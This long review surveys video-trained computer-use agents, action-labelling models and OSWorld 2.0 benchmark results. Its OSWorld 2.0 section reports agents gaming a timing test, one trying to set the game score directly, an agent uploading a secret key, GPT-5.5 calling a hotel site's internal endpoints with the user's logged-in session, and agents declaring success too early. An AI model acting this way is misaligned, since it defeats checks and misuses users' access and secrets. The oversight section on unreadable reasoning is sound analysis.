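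Errors like these are easy to miss. In *Pixels to Keys*, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained IDMs on the racing game Trackmania, and they object that researchers often report only overall accuracy, which can hide failures on rare actions. If one shortcut makes up one key press in 500, an IDM that misses it every time can still be 99.8% accurate. Pillai and colleagues therefore also score each key separately. The usual measure is

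F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of predicted presses that really happened and recall is the share of real presses that the model found. Averaging F1 over all the keys gives a rare key as much weight as a common one, and the missed shortcut contributes a zero. Standard Intelligence has published neither an overall accuracy for its IDM nor a score for each key. Its typing test measures the finished FDM-1, which is useful but doesn't show which labels were wrong.

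*Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, notes that when models learn how an environment behaves, errors in inferred action labels build up at the edges of the data, where reliable examples are most needed. For computer control, those edges are the specialist programs that few people record. General computer control depends on handling these programs, but 40,000 hours of contractor recordings probably include little footage of them.

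Public video also covers some computer tasks more than others. A team member said there are many tutorials for complex programs such as Blender, Onshape and Fusion 360, but fewer recordings of people idly browsing. Recordings of people running payroll are presumably rarer still, because they would expose private information.

Pandey argues that video has an advantage over text because it shows people making mistakes and fixing them, so a model can learn to correct itself. This is plausible for livestreams, but tutorial makers often cut out their mistakes.

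Most actions in the videos aren't preceded by a transcript explaining what the person was trying to do. The company will need examples that pair a request with the work that satisfies it, and a larger training run won't create them.

The claim is therefore fair for the number of hours, and probably for pointing and clicking, but accurate typing, rare software and written instructions still depend on better data. Standard Intelligence partly concedes this, since it is considering a mix of contractor recordings and labelled video for larger runs.

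### The forecast and the money behind it

SiliconANGLE's *Standard Intelligence raises $75M to develop efficient computer use models* (2026) reported on 30 April that Sequoia and Spark Capital had led the funding round. Standard Intelligence had six employees at the time. Its *A Brief Fundraising Update* names the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, the engineer Milan Kovac and Andrej Karpathy among its individual backers and advisers. Six months earlier, Karpathy had told Patel that developers should build an agent on a pretrained language model. He may still hold that view, since an investor can back a project that will probably fail if the potential reward is large enough.

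Most of the money is for compute, and the company says the funding allows "several orders of magnitude" more of it than before. The company expects its models to become superhuman at general computer tasks, the way language models have at coding. It gives no date for this and no test for whether it has happened.

Sequoia Capital compares the plan to Tesla's self-driving software, which also learned from large amounts of video, and calls full video pretraining the only approach that can truly scale action data. Sequoia has money at stake, and "only" is too strong. Alibaba's agent also learned at a large scale, from its own attempts, though in far fewer programs than appear in people's screen recordings.

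Imitation is another problem for the forecast, because a model that learns to predict what people do will tend towards their skill and speed. OpenAI's Minecraft player learned to make a diamond pickaxe only after reinforcement learning. The comparison with coding also suggests that imitation is not enough, since developers train coding models on problems that a computer can check. Standard Intelligence has not described any reinforcement learning for FDM-1, but it already has some of what it would need. Its 80,000 virtual computers can restart from any saved state, so a model could try the same step thousands of times. Somebody would still have to define success for each task, which is slow work that Alibaba had to automate.

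### Oversight without written reasoning

Developers can read what a screenshot agent writes before it acts. The text may leave out some of what influenced the choice, but it can reveal a misunderstanding or a bad plan in time for them to intervene. FDM-1 produces no comparable text, so a supervisor can watch the screen, log the inputs and block certain programs, but can't read why the model is moving towards a button. A person also couldn't approve each action, because the model can act in every frame.

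Standard Intelligence says current alignment techniques, the methods for making a model pursue what its developers intend, are insufficient to steer a model that can learn as well as a person. It says it is studying small versions of this problem in controlled environments. SiliconANGLE reports that the company also plans to develop safety guardrails for computer-use models. The company has not yet explained how these would work on a model that leaves no written reasoning to inspect.

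## VideoAgentTrek and its successors: video used to train screenshot agents

Recordings like those used to train FDM-1 can also train an agent that works from screenshots and writes out its reasoning. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turned YouTube tutorials into training examples for a vision-language model. The team came from the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba's Qwen Team, which later built Qwen-CUA.

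### From a tutorial to a training example

VideoAgentTrek began with searches such as "Excel tutorial" and checked a sample of videos from each channel. If at least 80% of the sample was suitable, it took the whole channel, because people who post software tutorials tend to keep posting them. This produced 55,000 videos, or about 10,000 hours. Some of the footage showed slides or a presenter's face, so VideoAgentTrek used a small model to detect the mouse cursor. It kept stretches of at least six seconds with the cursor visible in 80% of the frames, which came to about 7,400 hours.

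The next problem is finding when each action happened. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 154 hours of recordings with logged inputs. Given a clip, the model lists the actions with their start and end times, such as a click from 1.5 to 2.0 seconds and typing from 3.5 to 5.5 seconds. Another model then fills in the details of each segment, such as where the click landed or what the person typed.

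Finally, GPT-5 writes a short reason for each step. It receives the action, the screen before and after, and a transcript of what the presenter said from a minute before the action to a minute after. Each step then consists of a screenshot, a reason and an action, the format screenshot agents already use. The team processed 39,000 videos this way and got 1.52 million steps.

The labels are rough. On held-out recordings, the detector found 70% of the actions, and 88% of the actions it reported were real. It found only 8% of single key presses, which often barely change the screen. When reviewers checked 500 recovered actions from unfamiliar tutorials, the details were right for 71% of clicks, 36% of key presses and 66% of actions overall.

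The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 26 billion tokens, almost all from the videos, and then on 8 billion tokens of human demonstrations, so that the cleaner data came last. It trained the comparison model only on the human demonstrations.

### A 70% gain of 6.5 points

The comparison model completed 9.3% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, and the model also trained on video completed 15.8%. The difference is 6.5 percentage points, or about 24 of the 369 tasks. Lu and colleagues correctly report this as a 70% relative improvement, but the percentage is large mainly because the baseline was so low.

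A 70% relative gain can't carry over to a model as strong as Claude Fable 5, which scored 86.0%, because the result would be 146%. If the 6.5-point gain carried over instead, Fable would reach 92.5% and fail about half as often. A more cautious estimate is that video training would remove about 7% of Fable's failures, as it did for the weak model, and add one point to its score. An experiment on a single small model can't show which estimate is closer.

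Some of the gain may come from the extra training or from GPT-5's reasoning rather than from the video. The video-trained model was trained on 26 billion tokens that the comparison model never got, and GPT-5, a much stronger model, wrote the reasoning in them. Using all of the video data instead of half raised the score from 13.3% to 15.7%, but it also increased the amount of computation and of GPT-5's reasoning.

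The video-trained model also improved when allowed more steps, from 14.1% with 20 steps to 15.8% with 50, while the comparison model stayed at 9.3%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the length of the tutorials, which average 39 steps. Their explanation is plausible, though the improvement amounts to only six tasks.

### When better labels matter

In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) took a simpler approach to labelling. Their IDM takes two consecutive screens and predicts the one action that led from the first to the second. To train it, they had a program browse live web pages and log its own actions, which produced over 600,000 examples without annotators. They then labelled 53,125 tutorials covering 69 programs, sampling the videos at one frame a second.

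In its most useful experiment, the team labelled the same videos with the new IDM and with TongUI, an earlier system that labels actions by prompting an existing computer-use agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. On a test set of web pages, the IDM got 91.7% of actions right and TongUI got 72.3%. The team then trained UI-TARS on each set of labels. Its OSWorld-Verified score rose from 27.3% to 31.1% with the IDM's labels but fell to 23.8% with TongUI's. On a set of Windows tasks, its score rose from 18.1% to 24.0% with the IDM's labels and fell to 12.9% with TongUI's.

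Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had almost no skill at computer use, improved with both sets of labels, from 1.9% to 13.0% with the IDM's and to 5.4% with TongUI's. A model with little skill can apparently learn something from poor labels that would only damage a trained agent, which may be why VideoAgentTrek's rough labels still helped. Improving strong agents with video will therefore probably require much better labels. The IDM's 91.7% test result is optimistic because its test pages came from the same automated browsing as its training data.

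*T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, November 2026), from the company Prentis AI, concentrates on shortcuts a model could learn from tutorial videos. Tutorial makers often mark the button they are about to click with a box or arrow, and the cursor is usually resting on the button just before the click. A model trained on such frames can learn to find the mark or the cursor instead of reading the screen. The team therefore rejected heavily annotated videos and searched backwards from each action for a frame in which the target was visible and the cursor was elsewhere. GPT-5.5 inferred the actions, and other models checked that each target was on the screen.

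This produced 938,000 steps from about 17,000 videos. After training on part of the collection, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 50.3% to 57.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and from 72.6% to 80.4% at carrying out single instructions on Android. It improved only from 63.6% to 65.2% on AgentNetBench, which compares an agent's choices with recorded human steps and gives no instruction for each step. When the original and video-trained models were both trained on 6,000 examples from the Android test's training set, the gap between them shrank from 7.8 points to 1.9. Xie and colleagues haven't tested the model on live tasks, so it's unknown whether it completes more of them.

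Video2GUI, by Xiong and colleagues (2026), also converts videos into sequences of actions for pretraining agents.

### Watching a tutorial when stuck

*Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an agent to use video tutorials during a task, as people often do, without being retrained. The system searches YouTube, divides the useful videos into short sequences and writes a goal for each. Before every action, the agent chooses the sequence that best fits its current screen, or none. If it chooses one, it sees that sequence's goal, actions and screenshots.

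The system found videos for 211 of 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks. Using them raised the success rate on those tasks from 46.8% to 50.3%, and across all tasks from 41.0% to 43.1%. Transcripts alone gave 46.7%, no improvement over using no video. The agent did worse when the team gave it all of a video's actions at once (45.8%) or left in irrelevant ones (46.6%), so part of the benefit comes from discarding most of a tutorial.

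Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Video-as-Experience*, also from November, let the agent listen as well. Their model, with 9 billion parameters, first tries the task alone. It then watches a narrated video of its own attempt and scores it from 0 to 9. If the score is below 7, it watches a tutorial, writes itself some guidance and starts again, for up to three attempts. The team trained it to write guidance that makes the correct actions easier to predict, using the reward

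reward = average over all steps of log p(correct action | task, screens and actions so far, guidance)

The system scored 50.0%, compared with 41.2% for the underlying Qwen model. With the same number of attempts but no tutorials, it scored 45.7%, so only about half the gain came from the videos. With silent videos, it scored 46.4%, which suggests that most of the tutorials' benefit came from the presenter's explanations. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding about transcripts if the words help mainly when the model can connect them to the picture.

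### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

The table shows results on live OSWorld-Verified tasks. For Video-as-Experience, both columns include repeated attempts, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the tutorials. The last column is the share of the baseline's failures that video removed.

| System | Use of video | Model or agent | Without video | With video | Gain in points | Failures removed |
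|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch and Learn | training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.9% | 13.0% | 11.1 | 11% |
| VideoAgentTrek | training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with human demonstrations | 9.3% | 15.8% | 6.5 | 7% |
| Watch and Learn | training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 27.3% | 31.1% | 3.8 | 5% |
| Watch and Learn | examples during the task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0% | 22.0% | 3.0 | 4% |
| Liu and colleagues | examples during the task | Jedi with GPT-5 mini | 41.0% | 43.1% | 2.1 | 4% |
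| Watch and Learn | examples during the task | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | 45.5% | 1.6 | 3% |
| Video-as-Experience | guidance between attempts | the team's 9B model | 45.7% | 50.0% | 4.3 | 8% |
| Watch and Learn | examples during the task | Jedi with o3 | 50.6% | 52.8% | 2.2 | 4% |
| Video-as-Experience | guidance between attempts | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.7% | 68.7% | 1.0 | 3% |

Gains from training clearly shrink for stronger models. Watch and Learn trained two models on the same videos and labels, and the stronger one gained about a third as much as the weaker one. Gains from examples given during the task shrink less, and the share of failures removed stays at around 3–4%. The smallest gains are hard to distinguish from chance, since 1.0 point is three or four tasks. With guidance that Gemini wrote for itself, the tutorials lowered its score slightly, to 67.4%.

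None of these systems started from a model near the current best scores. If examples still removed 3–4% of failures, they would add about half a percentage point to a model that scores 86%. For a lab already spending heavily on reinforcement learning, that gain is a weak reason to process millions of videos.

But OSWorld-Verified may understate the value of tutorials because its programs are so common. On 220 tasks from CUA-Gym, including PDF work that OSWorld-Verified doesn't cover, Sun and colleagues found that tutorials raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score by 2.2 to 2.6 points. In Liu and colleagues' web tests, videos recorded for the purpose added 10.2 points on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, but only 0.4 on a Reddit-like forum, where the agent already knew what to do. A strong model may therefore learn much more from a video about a program it has rarely seen than from another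 Excel tutorial.

### How well models can recover an action

F1 scores allow a rough comparison between labelling systems. VideoAgentTrek's detector, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.70, has an F1 of 0.78. *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* describes an open model, released by the research group p(doom), that reaches 0.86. If its precision and recall were equal, it would find 86 of every 100 real actions, and 14 of every 100 it reported would be false.

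The model takes ten screenshots covering about two seconds and predicts the key presses, clicks, scrolling and mouse movements that occurred. It predicts the direction of mouse movements almost exactly but their size less reliably, and its predictions explain only 66% of the variation in the real movements. The test had only 44 clips, all of office-type work on a Mac, and p(doom) warns that the model can confuse Mac shortcuts with those of other systems.

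*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tests whether general vision-language models understand what happened between two screenshots. It has 1,550 pairs of screenshots taken just before and after an action on a Linux desktop. The best F1 was 0.96 for recognising clicks but only 0.76 for drags. When models did recognise a drag, they usually located its start and end points well. In another 463 questions, the model has to put three screenshots from one session in order or spot one from a different session. The best models got about 65% of these right, and many errors came from repeating the order in which the screenshots were given.

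These scores probably overstate how well the models would label ordinary video. Pillai and colleagues kept only 63% of their candidate questions, and they kept questions about pairs of pictures only when the two pictures pointed to a single action. Real tutorials also contain ambiguous cases, such as saving a file, which may change one character in a title bar.

An agent must make the same kind of judgement after each of its own actions. A model that can't distinguish a new screen from one left over from an earlier step may mistake a failed click for a successful one.

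### Learning what an action will do

A before-and-after pair can also train a model to predict the next screen. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions*, used a model that can both read and generate images. They trained it to draw the next screen from the current one and an action, and to infer the action from the two screens:

total loss = error in the next screen + λ × error in the inferred action

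They set λ to 0.25 for desktop data, then trained the model to follow instructions. The pairs came from recorded demonstrations with logged actions, but a good enough IDM could supply more from web video.

This extra stage raised the AgentNetBench score from 67.1% to 69.5% when the later training used 18,000 Windows and Mac demonstrations. The 320,000 screen pairs came from those same demonstrations, so the improvement required extra training but no new recordings. The gain was larger, from 56.9% to 63.1%, when the later training used only Linux demonstrations. AgentNetBench consists of Windows and Mac tasks, so part of that gain probably came from training on Windows and Mac screens in the extra stage.

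Predicting the next screen as a full image is slow, and the details may not matter. If pressing Send leads to a login page, the agent needs to know that it must log in, not what the page looks like. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model to predict a compact numerical summary of the next screen. An existing agent proposes several actions, and the new model chooses among them. The model predicts the summary only during training, so it adds little delay in use.

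On AndroidWorld, a test of live phone tasks, this improved five agents by 4.5 to 12.5 points. GPT-5.6, one of the stronger agents, rose from 54.5% to 61.6%. Qwen3-VL-8B gained the most, rising from 27.7% to 40.2%, but 8.7 of those 12.5 points came from training a second model to choose between actions. Learning to predict consequences added the other 3.8 points, a useful gain but much smaller than the 15 points GameWAM lost in Minecraft without frame prediction.

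### What separate steps leave out

If someone in a tutorial spends six seconds tracing the outline of a face with the mouse, a video at 30 frames a second contains 180 cursor positions. T2T stores only the start and end points of a drag, so the outline becomes a straight line, or nothing if the person ends where they began. Watch and Learn can represent a drag as a press, several movements and a release, but at one frame a second it would keep only about six positions.

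Sampling frames also loses some timing information, so two quick clicks between frames can become one. T2T waits for animations to finish before it takes its pictures, which makes the steps clearer but removes any example of a person acting while the screen is moving. An agent trained on such steps can learn that the next step is to drag a slider, but not how to slow down near the right value or correct an overshoot before letting go.

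*CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) preserves these details. Experts carried out about 10,000 tasks in 87 open-source programs, including Blender and the drawing program Krita, while software recorded the screen continuously at 30 frames a second and logged the cursor's movements. The recordings total 55 hours, or about 20 seconds per task, so they show precise movement better than long projects.

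Nayak and colleagues describe CUA-Suite as more than 2.5 times the size of the largest existing open dataset, which has 2 million screenshots. They get this ratio by counting each screenshot as one frame of 30-frame-a-second video, which puts the older dataset at less than 20 hours. Standard Intelligence gave the same figure when it argued that data was scarce. But if each screenshot stood for five seconds of work, the older dataset would cover about 2,800 hours. It has far less movement than CUA-Suite, but not necessarily fewer examples of what to do next.

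Existing screenshot agents struggled with these programs. A reviewer checked 576 steps by OpenCUA-32B, an open agent from 2025, and found that the agent chose the right kind of action 86% of the time but the right place on the screen only 52%. In an automatic test, it did worst in creative programs and those built around a drawing canvas.

The recordings could be used to compare a model trained on the continuous video with one trained on screenshots from the same sessions, but Nayak and colleagues leave that experiment to future work. Fifty-five hours may be too little to test the potential of video training, since Standard Intelligence used 40,000 hours just to train the IDM that labelled FDM-1's videos.

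## OSWorld 2.0: where agents fail on long tasks, and how often they avoid the screen

A typical task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes. Its successor, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026), released in June 2026, has 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

### What a task contains

Each task begins on a virtual computer set up to look used, with open documents, browser tabs, old messages and files on the desktop. The team hosts 31 resettable websites of its own, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. The desktop programs include LibreOffice, the video editor Shotcut and the design program FreeCAD. About three quarters of the tasks involve at least two programs or websites.

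Annotators trained by the team wrote about 90% of the tasks after learning each field from tutorials and manuals and by trying the software. The team also asked a language model for ideas, but its suggestions tended to involve unrealistic files and strings of unrelated operations. The tasks are therefore informed outsiders' careful reconstructions of professional work rather than a sample of real jobs.

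In ten of the tasks, the situation changes while the agent is working, for example because a new email or chat message arrives. Six tasks, including at least one of those ten, lack something that only the user can provide. The agent can ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that answers only from the facts it was given for that task.

OSWorld 2.0 scores each task on the final state of the computer, using an average of about 27 checks. Programs do most of the checking, but a language model judges matters such as whether an email suits its purpose, and these judgements make up 11.5% of the total score. The partial score gives credit for each check passed, while the strict score counts only tasks that passed them all. An agent that passed each of 27 independent checks 95% of the time would get a strict score of only 25%.

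### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the agent has to claim back the costs of attending a machine learning conference and giving a talk at Stanford. The user says the receipts are in the inbox, the charges can be checked against the bank account, and the necessary personal details are in an earlier claim.

The agent started with the university's reimbursement policy, which was already open. By step 9 it had found the account codes for each kind of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare. It then went to the inbox, which held a conference registration, flight itineraries and two Airbnb receipts. One receipt listed $1,846.00 for four nights, a $260.61 service fee, $247.38 in tax and a total of $2,353.99, and the agent had to pick out the total.

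At step 139 the agent opened the earlier claim to get the employee number and cost centre, which appeared nowhere else. At step 249 it filtered the bank's transactions by travel and found the four charges that matched the flights and the accommodation. It then wrote a short Python program in a terminal window to assemble three Word documents of evidence. From step 290 it filled in the new claim, which needed five expense lines, and submitted everything at step 492.

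The claim scored 0.76. The agent had entered the wrong location for some daily allowances and left a few images out of the attachments. A finance department would probably send it back, so the strict score of zero seems fair. No single action was hard, but the agent had to enter a code from step 9 and an employee number from step 139 in a form it started at step 290. Yuan and colleagues also describe an email that arrives midway and an inconsistency the agent should raise with the user, but the published steps of this attempt show neither.

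### The first results, and what a finished task costs

All the models worked from screenshots and had a limit of 500 steps. The first three in the table could send several actions at once. The last column is the cost of an attempt divided by the strict score, because customers pay for failed attempts too.

| Model | Strict score | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
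| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 | $143 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 | $136 |

MiniMax M3 has a low cost per finished task, at $52, but it finished only five of 108 tasks, and someone would have to check every attempt to find those five. If a person earning $60 an hour needs 15 minutes per check, that adds $15 per attempt and raises the cost of a finished task to about $380 for MiniMax M3, $312 for GPT-5.5 and $267 for Opus 4.7. At the same wage, a person would do the median task for $96. Even this comparison favors the agents, because the tasks they finish are mostly the shorter ones.

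On tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 had a strict score of 24% and Opus 4.7 scored 20%. Both fell to about 5% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M3 all failed to finish any of the 17 longest tasks. Yuan and colleagues left Opus 4.8 out of this comparison. With only 17 tasks, a score of zero isn't distinguishable from 5%, since an agent that succeeds one time in 20 would fail all of them about 42% of the time, but the fall from 24% is much too large to be luck.

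Running out of steps doesn't fully explain the agents' failures. GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% with a limit of 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7, sending one action at a time, improved from 4.6% with 150 steps to 13.0% with 300, but reached only 13.9% with 500.

An agent can also cause damage and still get a high strict score. The benchmark runs some separate safety checks that don't affect the main score. In one task, Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine learning project and upload the code. It earned full marks, but the code it uploaded included a secret key that it had seen in the files and ignored.

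### Newer scores don't line up

Strict scores have roughly doubled since June, but the benchmark's organisers issued a new version of the tasks in August, and companies have run it in different ways. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, keeps an *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard that ranked Claude Opus 5 first in early December. Steel.dev collects results from many sources and records the conditions under which each was run.

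| System | Strict score | Partial score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's board, maximum effort |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, August tasks with later changes to tasks and grading, average of five runs |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI's board, maximum effort |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular, $15.70 per task |
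| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI's board, maximum effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, August tasks that work offline, about 40 minutes per task |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 69.2% | Google, August tasks that work offline, best of three runs |

In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes its changes as repairs to task setup and grading scripts, which it also reported to the benchmark's authors. It reran two older models under the same conditions, so the comparison among its own models is fair. Opus 5 had a strict score of 39.6%, and Fable 5 had 36.1%. Fable 5.1 ran with its production safeguards on and scored zero whenever they stopped a task, so its score may slightly understate what it can do.

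Opus 5's partial score varies widely with the test conditions. It is 68.3% in one Snorkel run, 70.2% in the authors' run on the offline tasks, 70.6% in Anthropic's first report, 75.4% in Anthropic's later one and 77.7% at the top of Snorkel's leaderboard. That 9.4-point range is larger than the 5.3-point gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The best available comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI uses the offline tasks and official settings, for which OpenAI lists Astra at 72.6% and Opus 5 at 70.2%. OpenAI published no strict score for Astra, so nobody outside the company can say how often it fully completes a task.

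The cost per finished task has probably fallen a good deal. Simular's agent costs $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per finished task at its strict score, which is less than a sixth of the June figure for Opus 4.8. Simular reported this result itself and is one of the benchmark's co-authors.

### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam also tests agents on long professional jobs, but it gives them a command line, file operations and web access as well as the screen. Yuan and colleagues report that only 34% of its public tasks list a graphical program as the main tool. The benchmark mostly measures whether an agent can get work done on a computer by any available means.

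In OpenAI's September table, GPT-6 Astra scores 59.3%, Claude Opus 5 55.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 53.6% and Claude Fable 5 48.7%. GPT-6.2 Astra later led Fable 5.2 by about five points, but the two are nearly tied on version 1.1 of the test, where Snorkel AI lists them at 47.5% and 46.9%, with Alibaba's Qwen 4 at 46.7%.

In July, Steelman Labs reported 26.2% as the best result. Some of the rise since then must be real progress. But GPT-6.2 Astra's score differs by about 17 points between OpenAI's figures and version 1.1, so the tasks or the scoring must account for much of these differences.

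### Why the agents failed

Yuan and colleagues read through the attempts and concluded that the agents carried out individual actions, such as clicking and coding, well. They failed mainly because they dropped requirements, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and handed in work without checking it.

A purchase-order task illustrates the first two faults. A manager has posted rules in a chat channel for approving requests, and the agent has to fill in an order form. While the agent reads one colleague's request, the manager changes their mind about a camera, and a notification appears in the corner of the screen. A later message raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different supplier. The agent must notice each message, work out which earlier decisions are now wrong and correct them. Opus 4.7 kept the form in good order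 but missed a late approval. Taking screenshots more frequently would not have been enough, because agents often saw such messages but carried on with the old plan.

In another task, the agent fills in a student visa form. The applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000, and the programme costs $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the form anyway. Opus 4.7 stopped and asked for a new certificate, then noticed that the replacement had the same account number and deposit date as the old one and asked about that too. Catching these problems takes judgement about evidence, which has little to do with how the agent moves a mouse.

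The team also had GPT-5.5 label four models' attempts, and people then checked the labels. Depending on the model, 84% to 95% of attempts ended in a state that was plausible but wrong in some detail. Between 75% and 83% stopped or declared success too early. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and fixing mistakes.

This counts against the view that control is the bottleneck. Even perfectly accurate clicking would not have helped the agent choose which location to use for a daily allowance. Video-trained models face the same demands and have so far shown less ability to meet them. FDM-1's 100-minute context would be just long enough for the median task at a person's pace, but Standard Intelligence hasn't published a test of the model's long-range memory.

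*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) supports the diagnosis with an experiment in better record-keeping. It divides the work among three copies of a model. A manager keeps a written list of requirements and confirmed facts, but can't see or control the computer. It gives one subtask at a time to an executor, which starts each with a fresh context. An auditor then inspects the result, but can't see the executor's reasoning and isn't allowed to change anything. The manager records as completed only what the auditor has confirmed.

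With this arrangement, Qwen 3.7-Plus's strict score on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 2.8% to 8.3%, or from three tasks to nine, and its partial score rose from 21.5% to 35.2%. Opus 4.7 went from seven completed tasks to twelve on a subset of 34. The models' weights, and so their skill with a mouse, stayed the same. The arrangement let the manager choose between the screen and the command line, which may explain some of the gain. But it also raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's score from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses only the command line, so better memory and checking help on their own. On OSWorld 2.0, the arrangement used 3.6 times as many output tokens.

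Some of the benchmark's own data are evidence against the view that these agents have sound basic control. According to its labels, Opus 4.7 had trouble reading or using the visible interface in 46% of its attempts, and Sonnet 4.6 did in 53%. This category includes more than missed clicks, and a problem in an attempt did not necessarily ruin it, but trouble in about half of attempts is still a high rate.

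Yuan and colleagues write that the lowest scores came on tasks with hidden or changing information, but the averages don't show this clearly. Opus 4.7's partial score was 50.4% on tasks that required it to infer unstated information and 52.5% on those with many items to track. It did worse on tasks that needed visual precision (43.9%) or involved editing images, video, sound or 3D models (44.0%). They rely more on a second analysis of whether an agent reached a given difficulty and failed because of it. This is a better test because most tasks contain several difficulties at once, but the result depends on how someone interprets each attempt.

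Tasks that are quick for people can still be hard for agents. Of the nine tasks that appear to take a person less than half an hour, only one was easy for agents and four were hard. OSWorld 2.0 attributes this to demands that people barely notice, such as closing a moving window or seeing whether an edited picture looks right.

One video-editing task shows what an agent loses by working from still pictures. The agent had to reproduce a reference film in Shotcut from three raw clips. It couldn't play the film, so it extracted single frames and guessed at what happened between them. The frames showed which effects the editor had used, but not how long a transition lasted or how fast the text moved. A model that takes in continuous video would at least have received that information.

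Memory and checking therefore seem to be the larger problems in these workflows, but control and perception still cause a good share of the failures, especially in creative work.

### Do agents avoid the screen because they use it badly?

Steelman Labs thinks the diagnosis misses a simpler fault, that "interface-using agents mostly avoid the interface". It argues that large models are poor at controlling a mouse in real time, so they look for elaborate workarounds, which leave less effort for planning and checking. If so, better control would also reduce the failures that look like forgetfulness. The company is developing a rival design, so it has a reason to see the problem this way.

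OSWorld 2.0's best example of an agent avoiding the screen is a hotel booking. The user wants a particular suite at a Paris hotel and asks the agent to stop before the personal details. After several failed attempts to close a promotional window that kept moving across the page, and some trouble with unresponsive buttons, GPT-5.5 began to read the website's code through the browser's address bar. It found the internal addresses the site sends requests to and called them directly, using the user's logged-in session. At step 135 it was still working on a booking that a person could make with a few clicks, but it got full marks.

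In this case, trouble with the screen clearly came before the use of code. The benchmark contains many other uses of code, though, and the models differ greatly in how much they rely on it. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 put about 37% into them and a similar share into the screen. The gap is wider when tasks are counted by their main method: code was dominant in 71% of GPT-5.5's tasks and 14% of Opus 4.7's. Both sets of figures come from one run per model.

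Writing a program to produce three Word documents is an ordinary way to use a computer, and in the expense claim the agent did it by typing into a window on the screen. Steelman Labs goes too far when it writes that agents bypassed most tasks instead of solving them as intended. Yuan and colleagues count actions that bypass the visible interface separately, and found them in 27 of GPT-5.5's 108 tasks and 45 of Opus 4.7's. Most of Opus 4.7's cases involved changing the system's settings or software. Direct calls to a program's hidden interface, as in the hotel booking, occurred in only six of GPT-5.5's tasks and three of Opus 4.7's.

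Agents may also choose code because it works well. GPT-5.5 used about 37,000 output tokens per task, a quarter of what Opus 4.7 used, and had a slightly higher partial score. In one task, an agent had to black out every spider in a video game clip. It soon left the editing program and wrote a script that drew black boxes where it estimated the spiders to be, though nothing indicates that it had failed at clicking. The agent still had to see where the spiders were, and it scored 0.69 because it put one mask on the wrong side of the picture and made others too large.

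OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra points at small targets far more accurately than the model before it, yet OpenAI recommends that developers let it operate interfaces with short programs. This suggests that agents don't write code only to make up for poor control of the screen. Testing whether better control makes agents write code less often would require running the same model with and without a better controller, and nobody has published such a test.

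Avoiding the screen makes the benchmark harder to interpret. In one task, meant to test timing, the agent plays the dinosaur game built into Chrome. GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by inserting a program that read the picture and pressed the keys. Opus 4.7 tried to set the score directly. Yuan and colleagues judge that GPT-5.5's attempt did not test timing, but it still adds to the model's strict score.

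### Code as a third route

An agent that can write programs has a third route to general computer control, besides clicking on screenshots and learning from video. It can change files, run commands or call a program's API, and use the screen for the rest. For some work, this is clearly the best route. Renaming 500 files, for example, takes one line of code but a great many clicks. The result is also often easy to check, since a program can count the files and compare their names.

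Agents have to work through the screen when a program has no other interface. Song and colleagues describe an agent that reasons correctly and makes a good plan but can't carry it out because the software has no stable API. Their system, AppAgent-Claw, records a task on the screen so that it can be replayed. A person or another agent reviews the recording, describes the steps and marks any text that should change between uses, such as the body of a message. An agent can then run the whole task with a single command, and no model has to look at the screen.

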